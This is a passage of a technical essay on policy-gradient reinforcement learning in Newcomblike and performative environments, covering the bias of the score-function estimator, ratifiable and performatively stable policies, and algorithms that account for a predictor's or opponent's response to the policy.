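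The estimator goes wrong because it uses the average one-boxing episode to judge the effect of one-boxing more often. A small rise in p affects only episodes with u just above 0.6, where the agent would switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. The box is empty in these episodes, so the agent loses 5 by switching. The box is full only when u is below 0.5, and the agent already one-boxes in those episodes.

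Comparing u with p and p′ in the same way gives the general formulas. If p is at least p′, the box is full with probability p′/p given one-boxing and never full given two-boxing, so d = p′/p. If p is below p′, the box is always full given one-boxing and full with probability (p′ − p)/(1 − p) given two-boxing, so d = (1 − p′)/(1 − p). In both cases, as p approaches p′, d approaches 1 and the estimator's mean approaches +5p(1 − p), the negative of the full gradient. The omitted term is −10d · p(1 − p). The estimator points towards one-boxing when d is above one half, which is when p lies between 2p′ − 1 and 2p′.

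If the saved copy never changes and p′ is 0.5, this range includes every p the policy can reach. The learner therefore drifts towards always one-boxing, and its return falls from 7.5 towards 5, although two-boxing would have returned nearly 10. This is the reverse of the original failure, since the agent learns to one-box when two-boxing is better.

If the predictor updates its copy after every round, the bias is useful in the long run. Suppose the copy is always one round old, the learner and the copy both start at p = 0.50, and the step size is 1. The learner's p goes 0.50, 0.78, 0.82, 0.90, and its return goes 7.5, 6.1, 8.7, 8.7. The first update lowers the return because the learner takes the transparent box less often before the predictor has responded. After that, the return stays above its starting level and approaches 10. Without the shared seed, the same delay led the learner to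 two-box, and its return fell towards 5.

### When a shared seed is enough

Policy-gradient methods handle seed-sharing predictors correctly in the simplest case, where the predictor uses the current θ and the same u in every episode. Then λ is 1, the omitted term is zero and the learner comes to one-box. To a predictor that knows the seed, the agent is a deterministic program. Training sets this program before the predictor examines it, so training seems to amount to making a commitment and being rewarded for it.

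Sharing the seed alone does not guarantee that the expected return from each action stays the same when θ changes, as the old-parameter case shows. Sharing the current θ as well is not enough if the environment uses u for anything besides computing the action, as in the earlier example that paid 10u for one action. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect copy, the expected return from each action does stay the same, because the contents of the box depend on u only through the action.

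The random number also has to change between episodes. Suppose u is 0.7 every time and the policy starts at p = 0.5. The agent and its copy two-box in every episode, so the payout is always 5. The score is −0.5 and each estimate is −2.5, so p falls, and the agent never one-boxes and never receives the payout of 10. If u were 0.3 every time, the agent would one-box from the start and p would rise, but only because the payout is positive. Subtracting the average payout as a baseline would reduce every estimate to zero in both cases. Ordinary training avoids this problem even when an engineer fixes the seed to make a run repeatable, because the generator still produces new numbers throughout the run.

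A more serious problem arises when the agent can see the forecast. In the earlier glass-box version, the agent one-boxes with probability p if it sees a full box and r if it sees an empty one. The predictor runs a copy of the policy as if the box were full, using the agent's u, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. Suppose p = 0.8 and r = 0.2.

When u is below 0.8, the box is full. The agent sees this, uses the same u, and one-boxes for 10. When u is above 0.8, the box is empty, and since u is also above 0.2, the agent two-boxes for 5. The expected return is 10p + 5(1 − p), so the full gradient with respect to the parameter that controls p is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8.

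The basic estimator gives 1.6, which is in the right direction but twice the right size. The agent sees a full box in 80% of episodes and always one-boxes in them, so each contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the learner subtracts a baseline equal to the value of the state, which is 10 when the box is full, each of these contributions becomes zero. An actor-critic learner with a perfect critic would therefore never change p.

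The baseline changes the estimator's mean here because the state depends on u, the random number that also decides the action. The agent sees a full box only when u is below p, so in that state it always one-boxes, and the score is always 0.2 instead of averaging zero. The learner could restore the zero average by drawing a new number after it sees the box. But the predictor would then no longer share the number that decides the action, so it would be a parameter-reading predictor again.

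## Where the biased ascent comes to rest

In the running example, a learner that follows the score-function estimator drifts towards two-boxing from every starting point. In other environments, the estimator's mean can be zero at several policies, and the learner approaches some of them and moves away from others.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues distinguish strong and weak ratifiability. A strongly ratifiable policy takes only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. The term "ratifiability" comes from a doctrine in decision theory that separates a decision from the act it selects. On this view, a decision is rational only if the selected act still looks best assuming the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

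Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Under it the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would pay 0 instead of 5. Every other policy fails the test because it one-boxes at least some of the time, when two-boxing would pay 5 more. For example, if the policy always one-boxes, the opaque box is full and two-boxing would pay 15 instead of 10.

The theorem for value-based learners has two conditions. In the limit, the learner must take only actions with the highest estimated value. If its policy converges, its estimates must also converge to the true values under that policy. Any policy it converges to is then strongly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often. If the policy included an inferior action, that action's estimated value would eventually fall below the highest, and the learner would stop taking it. Standard tabular methods, such as Q-learning and SARSA,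 meet the second condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will converge. Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but in Death in Damascus the only one is an even mixture of the two actions. A learner that always favours a single action cannot reach that policy.

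A learner that stops exploring satisfies only a weaker condition. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have equal expected returns, even if an action it never takes would be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing.

### Zeros of the estimator's mean

The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, but the estimator's mean leads to similar conditions. Suppose that the policy has one parameter for each action and that π(a) is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. This is the softmax policy, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses for ordinary Markov decision processes. For a single decision, the component of the gradient for action a is

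π(a) · A(a),

where A(a) is the action's advantage. In a Newcomblike environment, the same product gives the mean of the score-function estimator, with the advantage calculated at the current policy. The mean is zero only if every action has either zero probability or zero advantage. In other words, all the actions the policy takes must have equal expected returns, which is weak ratifiability.

Always one-boxing therefore counts as a zero point. The estimator's mean in the running example, −5p(1 − p), approaches zero as p approaches 1. But the learner will not settle there, because the mean is negative for every p between 0 and 1.

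With two actions and returns that vary continuously with p, a learner that follows the exact mean can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. If p approached a value between 0 and 1 at which one action was better, the mean would not shrink to zero, so θ would keep moving in the same direction and carry p away. If p approached 1 although the other action was better there, every update would lower p once it was close enough to 1. The same reasoning applies at 0.

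Game theory has a similar result. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (2009) considers replicator-like dynamics, in which successful actions spread at a rate that depends on how common they already are. Every Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is a stationary point of these dynamics. A stationary point may not be a Nash equilibrium, but every stable one is.

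A learner can take a long time to leave an unstable point. With a step size of 1, a learner that starts out one-boxing 99.9% of the time takes about 200 rounds to fall to 50%, and after the first 100 it still one-boxes about 99.8% of the time. If it starts at 99.99%, it takes about 2,000 rounds. An engineer who stopped training early could easily conclude that the learner had settled on one-boxing.

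*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that in ordinary problems the delay can be much longer when there are more actions. When the learner tries an action even worse than its usual one, the update reinforces the usual action and can at first make the best action less likely. To shorten the delay, Mei and Osband weight each update by the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal, which is larger for rarer actions. In Newcomb's problem, this weighting would probably just make the learner abandon one-boxing sooner.

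### Stable and optimal policies

Research on performative reinforcement learning has different terms for the same end points. Let V(π′; π) be the expected return of following policy π′ in the environment that π brings about. Mandal and colleagues call π performatively stable if no π′ makes V(π′; π) higher than V(π; π), and performatively optimal if V(π; π) is as high as possible. The idea of stability comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which is about predictive models that change the data they are meant to predict.

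For a single decision, performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability. In the running example, the stable policy is always two-boxing, which returns 5, and the optimal policy is always one-boxing, which returns 10.

The learner can move toward the optimum at first. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Action a yields a reward of 1/2 − εp and action b yields 1/2 + εp, where ε is a small positive number. The table uses ε = 0.2 and lists the slopes as multiples of p(1 − p).

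| p | Expected return | True slope | Estimator's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | −0.52 | −0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.516 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.500 | +0.20 | 0 |

A learner that starts at p = 0.9 improves until it reaches the optimum at p = 0.25. It then continues towards the stable policy at p = 0, where performance is 0.025 lower than at the optimum.

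The loss can be far larger. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which both actions lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also earns 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and returns about 0.5. This policy is not even weakly ratifiable, because it takes both actions although the first always earns 1 more. The estimator's mean is p(1 − p), so the learner moves steadily towards p = 1. If it starts at p = 0.5, its return falls from 0.5 to −24.

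Much of the work on performative reinforcement learning has treated stability as the goal. Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, which finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it and starts again. They prove that this converges to a stable policy of a modified problem, in which a penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty must be large compared with the strength of the environment's response. They prove a similar result for a learner that takes one gradient step per deployment, also treating the current environment as fixed.

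Stability is attractive partly because it is easier to check. An agent can test whether its policy is stable by comparing actions in the environment it already faces. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, explains that optimality is harder to certify because data from one deployed model generally give no information about how another would perform once deployed.

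### Local and global stability

When a task has several steps, an agent may be unable to gain from small changes to its policy and still be able to gain from a large one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, separates the two cases. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time that the current policy π spends in state s. The local stability gap is

1/(1 − γ) · max over π′ of Σ d(s) Σ [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a),

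where the first sum is over states, the second is over actions, and Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the environment that π brings about. A policy is locally stable if this gap is zero. The global gap has the same formula, except that the share of time in each state is that of the alternative policy π′. It equals the most that the agent could gain by switching to any other policy while the environment kept responding to π.

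Mandal proves that a policy is locally stable exactly when it is a stationary point of the environment it induces. With that environment held fixed, no small shift in the policy's action probabilities increases the return to first order. For a single policy, a local gap of zero amounts to strong ratifiability in the states it visits. The gap avoids the false zeros of the softmax gradient because it does not multiply each action's advantage by the action's current probability. The policy of always one-boxing has a local gap of 5.

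A policy can be locally stable despite mistakes in states that the agent never visits. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or go on to a second room where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. Its policy is to stop, and to choose the worthless action if it enters the second room. Stopping is the better choice given that plan, so the policy is locally stable. It is not globally stable, because the agent would gain by changing both choices together. A softmax policy with finite parameters visits every state it can reach, so if its local gap is exactly zero, its global gap is zero too. The policy it approaches in the limit may leave some states unvisited.

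Mandal's more surprising example concerns mixtures, in which the agent draws one of several policies at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn. In a two-stage version, the agent chooses between two actions at each stage and receives a reward only if it survives both stages. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is fatal half the time, while environment B reverses the two. Each policy faces whichever environment is worse for it.

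If half the policies in the mixture very slightly favour the first action and the other half the second, the agent survives each stage about 75% of the time, and both stages about 56% of the time. Averaged over the two environments, both actions are equally safe at each stage, so the local gap is almost zero. But an agent that always took the first action would survive 100% of the time in A and 25% of the time in B, averaging 62.5%. Mandal proves that every mixture in this problem has a global gap above a fixed positive amount.

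A mixture can describe a learner that never settles, since the policies the learner uses over a long run form one. Mandal gives an algorithm whose mixture approaches local stability in any environment, even one that responds abruptly to the policy. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. No such unconditional guarantee is possible for global stability. In a problem with one decision, such as Newcomb's, local and global stability are equivalent.

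### Nash players and Stackelberg leaders

In game theory, the difference between stable and optimal policies corresponds to a difference in how a player treats an opponent's reply. The expected return in the running example is 5 − 5p + 10p′, where p′ is the probability that the box is full. Suppose the predictor is a player whose only aim is to make p′ equal to p.

A player in a Nash equilibrium takes the other's strategy as given. For any fixed p′, the agent does best by two-boxing, so the only Nash equilibrium is p = p′ = 0, with a return of 5. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A leader who knows that p′ will equal p commits to one-boxing and gets 10.

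*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) expresses this contrast in terms of derivatives. A player in a simultaneous game follows the partial derivative of its payoff, which holds the other player's choice fixed. A leader follows the total derivative, which also accounts for how its choice changes the follower's reply. Here the partial derivative with respect to p is −5 and the total derivative is −5 + 10 = 5. Multiplying these by p(1 − p) gives the estimator's mean and the full gradient, respectively.

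The agent in Newcomb's problem is the leader, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy. But a score-function learner adjusts its policy as a Nash player would, and ends up with a Nash player's return.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) finds the same correspondence in strategic classification, where an institution publishes a classifier and people change their features to get a better result from it. The institution's Stackelberg equilibrium is the performatively optimal classifier.

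In some games, a leader loses nothing by playing like a Nash player. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, a policy can be ratifiable only if it is a maximin strategy, one that secures the best guaranteed payoff. A learner that settled in such a game would therefore get the highest return available to it.

### When the omission is harmless

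Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game in which the agent plays against an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. If p is the probability of choosing a, then a earns 2p on average and b earns 1 − p. The estimator's mean is

p(1 − p) · [2p − (1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(3p − 1).

The expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)². Its derivative with respect to p is 6p − 2, so the full gradient is 2p(1 − p)(3p − 1), which is twice the estimator's mean.

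Three policies are ratifiable: always a, always b, and choosing a with probability p = 1/3. From any p above 1/3, both the estimator and the full gradient lead to always choosing a, with a return of 2. From any p below 1/3, both lead to always choosing b, with a return of 1. The bias only halves the step size, so it is not what leads the learner to the worse convention. At p = 1/3 both gradients are zero, although this policy has the lowest return, 2/3.

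As in Death in Damascus, the estimator gives half the gradient because shifting either player's probability has the same effect on the return. Newcomb's payoffs lack this symmetry, and omitting the predictor's response to the policy parameters reverses the gradient's sign.

By the same reasoning, if n interchangeable copies share one payoff, an estimator that uses only one copy's score has a mean of one nth of the full gradient. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that when all players receive the same payoff, any local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one player could gain by switching to another action. If all the players shifted a little probability to that action, the most likely change would be that just one of them switched, which would raise the payoff, so the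 original strategy could not have been a local optimum. Therefore, if the agent reaches a local optimum of its true return in such a team, no single copy has a reason to deviate. This result requires the payoffs to be shared, or nearly so.

Ignoring the environment's response can even be an advantage. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies forecasters whose announcements influence the events they predict. Suppose that announcing a probability x of a bank run makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.5x, and that the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between x and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 otherwise). The only accurate announcement is 0.2, which has an average penalty of 0.16. Announcing 0 is inaccurate, but it lowers the average penalty to 0.1 by making a run less likely. A learner that differentiates the penalty with the true probability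 held fixed settles on 0.2, while one that includes its influence on that probability in the gradient learns to announce 0.

The paper points out that a policy-gradient learner would account for its influence here, because it treats the announcement as its sampled action and the public responds to that announcement. The omitted term is zero, as it is with a predictor that reads actions, and the learner learns to announce 0.

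### How much the environment's response can cost

Basu and colleagues divide the shortfall of a policy π, compared with an optimal policy π*, into two parts:

V(π*; π*) − V(π; π) = [V(π*; π*) − V(π*; π)] + [V(π*; π) − V(π; π)].

The first part is the effect of the environment's shift when the agent acts on π* throughout. The second is what the agent would gain by switching to π* if the environment kept responding to π. If π is stable, the second part cannot be positive, so the shortfall is at most the first part. For two-boxing in the running example, the first part is 10 − 0 = 10 and the second is 0 − 5 = −5, so the shortfall is 5.

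To bound the first part, Basu and colleagues assume that the environment is Lipschitz, meaning that its rewards and transition probabilities change by at most L_r and L_P times the change in the policy. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, the size of the first part is at most

2√2/(1 − γ) · [L_r + γ L_P R_max/(1 − γ)] · D,

where D measures how much the two policies differ. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical action probabilities and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. A change in the transitions carries an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because it can affect all later rewards.

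The published bound can fail because it takes D to be the average distance in the start states. Suppose Newcomb's problem follows an uneventful first step in which the one-boxer and the two-boxer act identically. Then D is zero, but the shift in the environment still reduces the return by 10γ. The bound holds if D is instead the largest distance in any state.

Even then, the bound can be very loose. In the running example, γ is 0, D is 1 and L_r is 20, because the average reward for each of the two actions rises by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1. The bound is about 57, while the actual shift lowers the return by 10 and no policy has a return above 10.

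With the imperfect predictor that Aryal and colleagues simulated, always one-boxing and always two-boxing earn the same at an accuracy of 0.75. The learner loses nothing by settling on two-boxing at that accuracy, but the bound is still about 28. At an accuracy of 0.76, the learner two-boxes every time and loses only 0.2 compared with the optimal policy, which always one-boxes.

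## Ways to recover the omitted term

A learner with access to the predictor, or with a good model of it, can calculate the omitted term. Otherwise it has to try several policies and compare their returns.

### Crediting the copy's action

The omitted term is easiest to recover when the predictor runs one copy of the agent with fresh random numbers and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. Each episode then contains two independent draws from the policy, but the score-function estimator includes only the score of the agent's action. The omitted term is the payout multiplied by the score of the copy's action, so we add that product to the estimate.

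If the copy one-boxes, the box is full and the agent's average payout is 15 − 5p. If the copy two-boxes, the average is 5 − 5p. The mean of the added product is therefore

p(1 − p) · [(15 − 5p) − (5 − 5p)] = 10p(1 − p),

which is exactly the omitted term. Adding the original mean of −5p(1 − p) gives the full gradient, 5p(1 − p).

The table shows the four equally likely episodes at p = 0.5.

| Agent | Copy | Payout | Sum of the two scores | Estimate |
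|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | 10 | +1 | 10 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | 5 | −1 | −5 |

The mean is 1.25, as it should be. The payout of 15, which used to push the learner towards two-boxing, now has no effect, because the agent got it by two-boxing while its copy one-boxed, and no change in θ makes both more likely. Subtracting the average payout of 7.5 as a baseline lowers the standard deviation from about 5.4 to 1.25. The baseline does not change the mean, because the copy's score also averages zero.

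The method extends to a predictor that takes a majority vote of several copies. The learner adds the scores of all the copies, and the estimate is correct even though a single vote can decide whether the box is full. But the estimate is noisier. At p = 0.5, the sum of 101 scores has a standard deviation of about 5, compared with 0.5 for one score. Local gradients do not work at all with a predictor that calculates p exactly and applies a threshold, and such a predictor runs no copy whose action the learner could credit.

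The same correction would work in the Tempting Button environment. In the 75% of turns without a button, a simulated push earns 2 less than a simulated refusal, so crediting the simulated action adds 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5 to the estimated slope of the average reward. Adding this to the original estimate of +0.5 gives the true slope of −1.

The learner needs to observe the copy's action, because the contents of the box are not always a substitute. Suppose the predictor runs a copy in half of the episodes and tosses a coin in the rest, so its accuracy is 0.75. One-boxing and two-boxing are then equally good policies, and the true slope is zero. At p = 0.5, crediting the copy's action whenever there is a copy adds 1.25 to the original mean of −1.25, which gives the correct slope of zero. A learner that treated every full box as a copy's decision to one-box would add 2.5 instead, giving a slope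 of 1.25, and would drift towards one-boxing even though it is no better than two-boxing.

Recovering the term also requires knowing where the random numbers used by the predictor's copy of the agent came from. If the copy used the same random number as the agent, the two actions are a single draw, and including a score term for each gives twice the true gradient. If the copy ran on an old version of θ, its action does not depend on the current θ and should add no score term for the current return. A company that runs both the agent and the predictor could record all this, but an outsider who predicts the agent has little reason to share it.

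### Differentiating a model of the environment

A learner that cannot inspect the predictor can instead use a formula for how the environment depends on θ. Suppose the learner models the probability of a full box as rising k times as fast as p. It then adds 10k · p(1 − p) to the estimator's mean and moves towards one-boxing if k is greater than one half. The model does not have to be accurate, as long as k is on the correct side of one half. But the learner has to get k from knowledge of the predictor or from episodes at several values of p.

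The PePG algorithm of Basu and colleagues applies this idea to tasks with many steps. In each iteration, it runs a batch of episodes, fits a value network to the returns and estimates the advantage of each action. It then updates θ using their performative policy gradient theorem. The algorithm requires a differentiable model of the environment to calculate the theorem's transition and reward terms.

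The proof of convergence assumes a softmax policy with one parameter for each action in each state, and an environment that responds smoothly to the policy. Basu and colleagues derive their most detailed results by assuming that the reward for an action is proportional to that action's parameter, up to a cap. Adding the same number to all the parameters in a state leaves a softmax policy unchanged, but under this assumption it raises every reward in that state. The learner can therefore earn more without behaving differently, which is impossible in a Newcomblike decision process, where the environment responds only to the policy.

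The guarantee is also weak. After enough iterations, the best policy found is within ε plus a constant multiple of 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. But if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the values of any two policies differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), which is of the same order as the error that remains. Basu and colleagues suggest that some error may be unavoidable in problems of this kind.

PePG was tested on an 8 × 8 grid in which two agents jointly steer one actor from a start to a goal past hazards. The learning agent proposes each move, and the other agent accepts it or takes a small penalty to override it. The other agent plans with a slightly different map, and its choices depend on the learner's whole policy. Each algorithm ran for 1,000 iterations on 20 random seeds, with 100 episodes per iteration.

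PePG's average return rose from about 0 to about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomising, reached about 11. RPO-FS, the repeated retraining method of Mandal and colleagues, stayed near 0. MDRR, a later retraining method that reuses data from earlier deployments, hardly improved. The RPO-FS policy settled almost immediately, while PePG's was still changing at the end.

Both rival methods look for stable policies, so the experiment shows that a learner can do much better by aiming for the optimum. It does not include a run of REINFORCE on the same grid, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the two extra terms. The size of the returns is also puzzling, because under the stated rules no step can gain or lose more than 0.55, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted return could not exceed 5.5. The published curves must use some other scale, so the ranking of the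 methods is more informative than the numbers.

### Comparing whole policies

Chen and Huang avoid modelling the environment by comparing the returns of complete policies. Their algorithm picks a random direction in the space of policies and creates two versions of the current policy, one moved a small distance δ in that direction and the other moved δ the opposite way. It deploys each version in the environment it brings about and divides the difference in return by 2δ. Averaging over many random directions gives an estimate of the full gradient. In the running example, the policies p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 return 8 and 7, which gives the correct slope of (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5.

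The algorithm then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the policy that, in each state, gives almost all its probability to the action with the highest estimated gradient. Every action keeps a small minimum probability because the entropy bonus makes the gradient unbounded as a probability approaches zero.

Chen and Huang prove that if the entropy bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's response, every policy at which the full gradient vanishes is performatively optimal. Their algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the optimum, so the leftover error in PePG's guarantee is avoidable. However, this is the optimum of an objective that includes the bonus, and a strong bonus favours policies that randomise. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

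The experiment has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy gives it. Both algorithms started from the uniform policy, under which every action earns 0.25. This policy is stable because no action looks better than another, so repeated retraining never left it. The new algorithm found much better policies. For example, always taking the same action would earn 1 per step, while the uniform policy earns 0.94 even with its entropy bonus.

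This is weaker evidence for the full gradient than it seems. By symmetry, the full gradient is also zero at the uniform policy, so a learner that followed it exactly would have been stuck there too. Since the uniform policy is not optimal, the condition for the guarantee cannot hold in this test. The algorithm could escape because its steps have a fixed length, so even a tiny error in the estimated gradient moves it a full step. It also used about 800,000 policy evaluations, over 401 iterations of 1,000 directions each, for a policy with only 20 probabilities.

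The same approach works on a neural network if the learner adds random noise to the whole parameter vector, runs each perturbed version in an environment that responds to it, and moves the parameters towards the versions with higher returns. The learner needs to know only that the predictor reads each version afresh. However, the estimates become noisier as the number of parameters grows.

### Critics that take the policy as input

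Comparing policies two at a time wastes information, because the learner uses each comparison for one update and then discards it. It could instead record every policy it has tried and fit a function to their returns. In the running example, the returns at p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 6, 7.5 and 9. A straight line through these points has a slope of 5, so the learner can improve its return by increasing p, without knowing why the return rises.

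In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) created a set of policies, measured the average return of each, and trained a neural network to predict the return from the policy. They then improved new policies by gradient ascent through the trained network, without further interaction with the environment. In a test with two states and 40 random policies, the network's gradients closely matched the true ones except near the edges of the policy space. In some experiments, the resulting policies were better than any in the training data.

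*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the critic of an actor-critic method the policy parameters θ as an additional input, so that the critic keeps what it has learned about earlier policies. This also lets the learner differentiate the value of each action with respect to θ. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product rule as Sutton and colleagues' proof. The first part of the resulting gradient is the effect of θ on the action probabilities, and the second is its effect on the action values, which the critic supplies directly. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the second part covers the effect of θ on the agent's later choices. In Newcomb's problem, which has no later choices, the second part is the omitted term.

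The critic has to learn from returns that each policy earned in its own environment, as the network of Harb and colleagues does. Bai and colleagues instead reuse episodes from one policy to evaluate another, which is valid only if the environment behaves the same under both. A critic that reused episodes from p = 0.8 would predict a return of 10 at p = 0.6, where the true return is 8, and so repeat the estimator's error.

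This requires a varied set of policies and many episodes. The policies p = 0.45 and p = 0.55 differ in return by only 0.5, while single payouts have a standard deviation of about 5.6. The learner needs about 250 episodes of each policy just to reduce the typical error of the comparison to 0.5. Predictions also become unreliable far from the policies in the data, so Harb and colleagues suggest limiting the number of gradient steps and checking regularly that performance is still improving. For example, a critic trained only on policies below p = 0.5 would have no data showing that the predictor fills the box above that threshold.

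Large policy networks are also unwieldy inputs, since they can have a million weights. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) describes policy fingerprinting, a solution introduced by Harb and colleagues. Instead of the weights, the critic takes as input the policy's action probabilities in a small number of artificial states. Training selects the states that most help the critic predict the return.

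*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out that many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and that fingerprints ignore these differences. This helps if the predictor responds only to the agent's behaviour. But a predictor that reads the raw weights can give different forecasts for two networks that behave identically, and a critic that relies on fingerprints cannot tell those networks apart. Such a critic would miss the main source of reward in the environment where Basu and colleagues made rewards proportional to the parameters.

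Researchers developed these critics for ordinary tasks. Bai and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed Markov decision process, and they report strong results controlling simulated dogs and humanoids. These experiments therefore show that the method can work with large networks, but not that it finds the omitted term when a predictor reads the policy.

### When the reader is another agent

A predictor may itself be an agent with something to gain, and it may be possible to differentiate through its reading of θ. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study two players who can read each other's parameters. Player 1 cooperates with probability

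p₁ = σ(θ₁ + kθ₂),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the coupling k sets how strongly the player responds to the other's parameter. Player 2's rule is the same with the subscripts exchanged. At k = 0, neither player reads the other.

They play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Player 1's expected payoff is

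U₁ = 3p₁p₂ + 5(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Raising θ₁ makes player 1 more likely to cooperate, and through the coupling it makes player 2 more likely to cooperate too. By the chain rule, the slope of U₁ in θ₁ is

−(1 + p₂) · p₁(1 − p₁) + k(4 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂).

The first part is the payoff player 1 loses by cooperating, and the second is the payoff player 1 gains from player 2's response. When both players cooperate with the same probability p, the slope is positive if k exceeds (1 + p)/(4 − p).

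| p | Cost of own cooperation | Benefit of the other's cooperation | Coupling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3/7 |
| Near 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |

Players who start near p = 0.5 therefore move towards cooperation if k is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

Todorov and colleagues confirmed the threshold in simulations of four games, using 100 values of k and 20 random starts for each. Their learners follow the full slope, which they calculate by changing each player's parameter slightly and recomputing the payoff. A learner that instead played the game and multiplied its payoff by the score of its sampled action would, on average, get only the first part of the slope. That part is negative for every value of k, so two such learners would always move towards defection.

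Even the full slope gives only a local direction. At k = 0.7, it points towards cooperation when both players are equally cooperative, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Suppose each player's θ is limited to the range −5 to 5 and both players are at 5, where each earns about 3. If player 1 moves to −4.5, it cooperates 27% of the time while player 2 still cooperates 86% of the time, and player 1's payoff rises to almost 4. No profitable deviation of this kind appeared in the simulations at k = 1.5.

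The coupling can also be hard to learn. In another experiment, Todorov and colleagues let the learners adjust how strongly they responded to their own and each other's parameters. Learners that began with a strong enough coupling reached high payoffs, but those that began with none did not reliably learn to cooperate. The model also assumes that each player has complete access to the other's parameters and that the response to them is smooth.

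### Opponents that learn

A learning opponent can react to an agent's parameters without reading them, because its next update depends on how the agent is currently playing. A change in θ therefore alters the opponent's later behaviour. As with a predictor that uses saved parameters, the score-function estimator correctly estimates the gradient of the current return and omits only the effect on later rounds.

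In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), the agent maximises its return after the opponent has taken one gradient step on the opponent's own objective, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains. The agent differentiates through that step because the step's size and direction depend on the agent's parameters.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) compares an ordinary learner with a LOLA learner in a simple bargaining game. A proposer either splits $10 equally or keeps $8 and offers $2. The responder always accepts an equal split but can reject an unequal one, in which case both get nothing. An ordinary learner as responder learns to accept unequal splits, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA learner may learn to reject them, because rejections teach the proposer to offer equal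 splits. Suppose the proposer offers an equal split half the time, the responder accepts unequal splits half the time, and the assumed learning rate is 1. Accepting more often then raises the responder's immediate payoff at a rate of 0.25 per unit of its parameter, but the effect on the proposer's next step lowers the responder's payoff at a rate of about 0.5.

A LOLA agent needs to know or estimate its opponent's parameters, objective and learning rate. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA is also sensitive to how a policy is parameterized. Two networks with identical behaviour but different weights behaved very differently after one update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learned to reciprocate when the policies were small tables, but often learned unconditional defection when they were neural networks. Their modified algorithm limits changes in behaviour rather than in weights,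 and it learned to reciprocate more reliably.

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid differentiating through a learning step. They assume that the opponent chooses actions according to a softmax of their values to the opponent. The agent influences these values by how it responds later, for example by punishing defection, so the modelled probability of each opponent action depends on the agent's parameters. The update is

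E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) · ∇( log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ],

where b is the opponent's action and π̂ is the model of its policy. In the usual actor-critic method, the second logarithm has a gradient of zero because the opponent's policy does not contain the agent's parameters.

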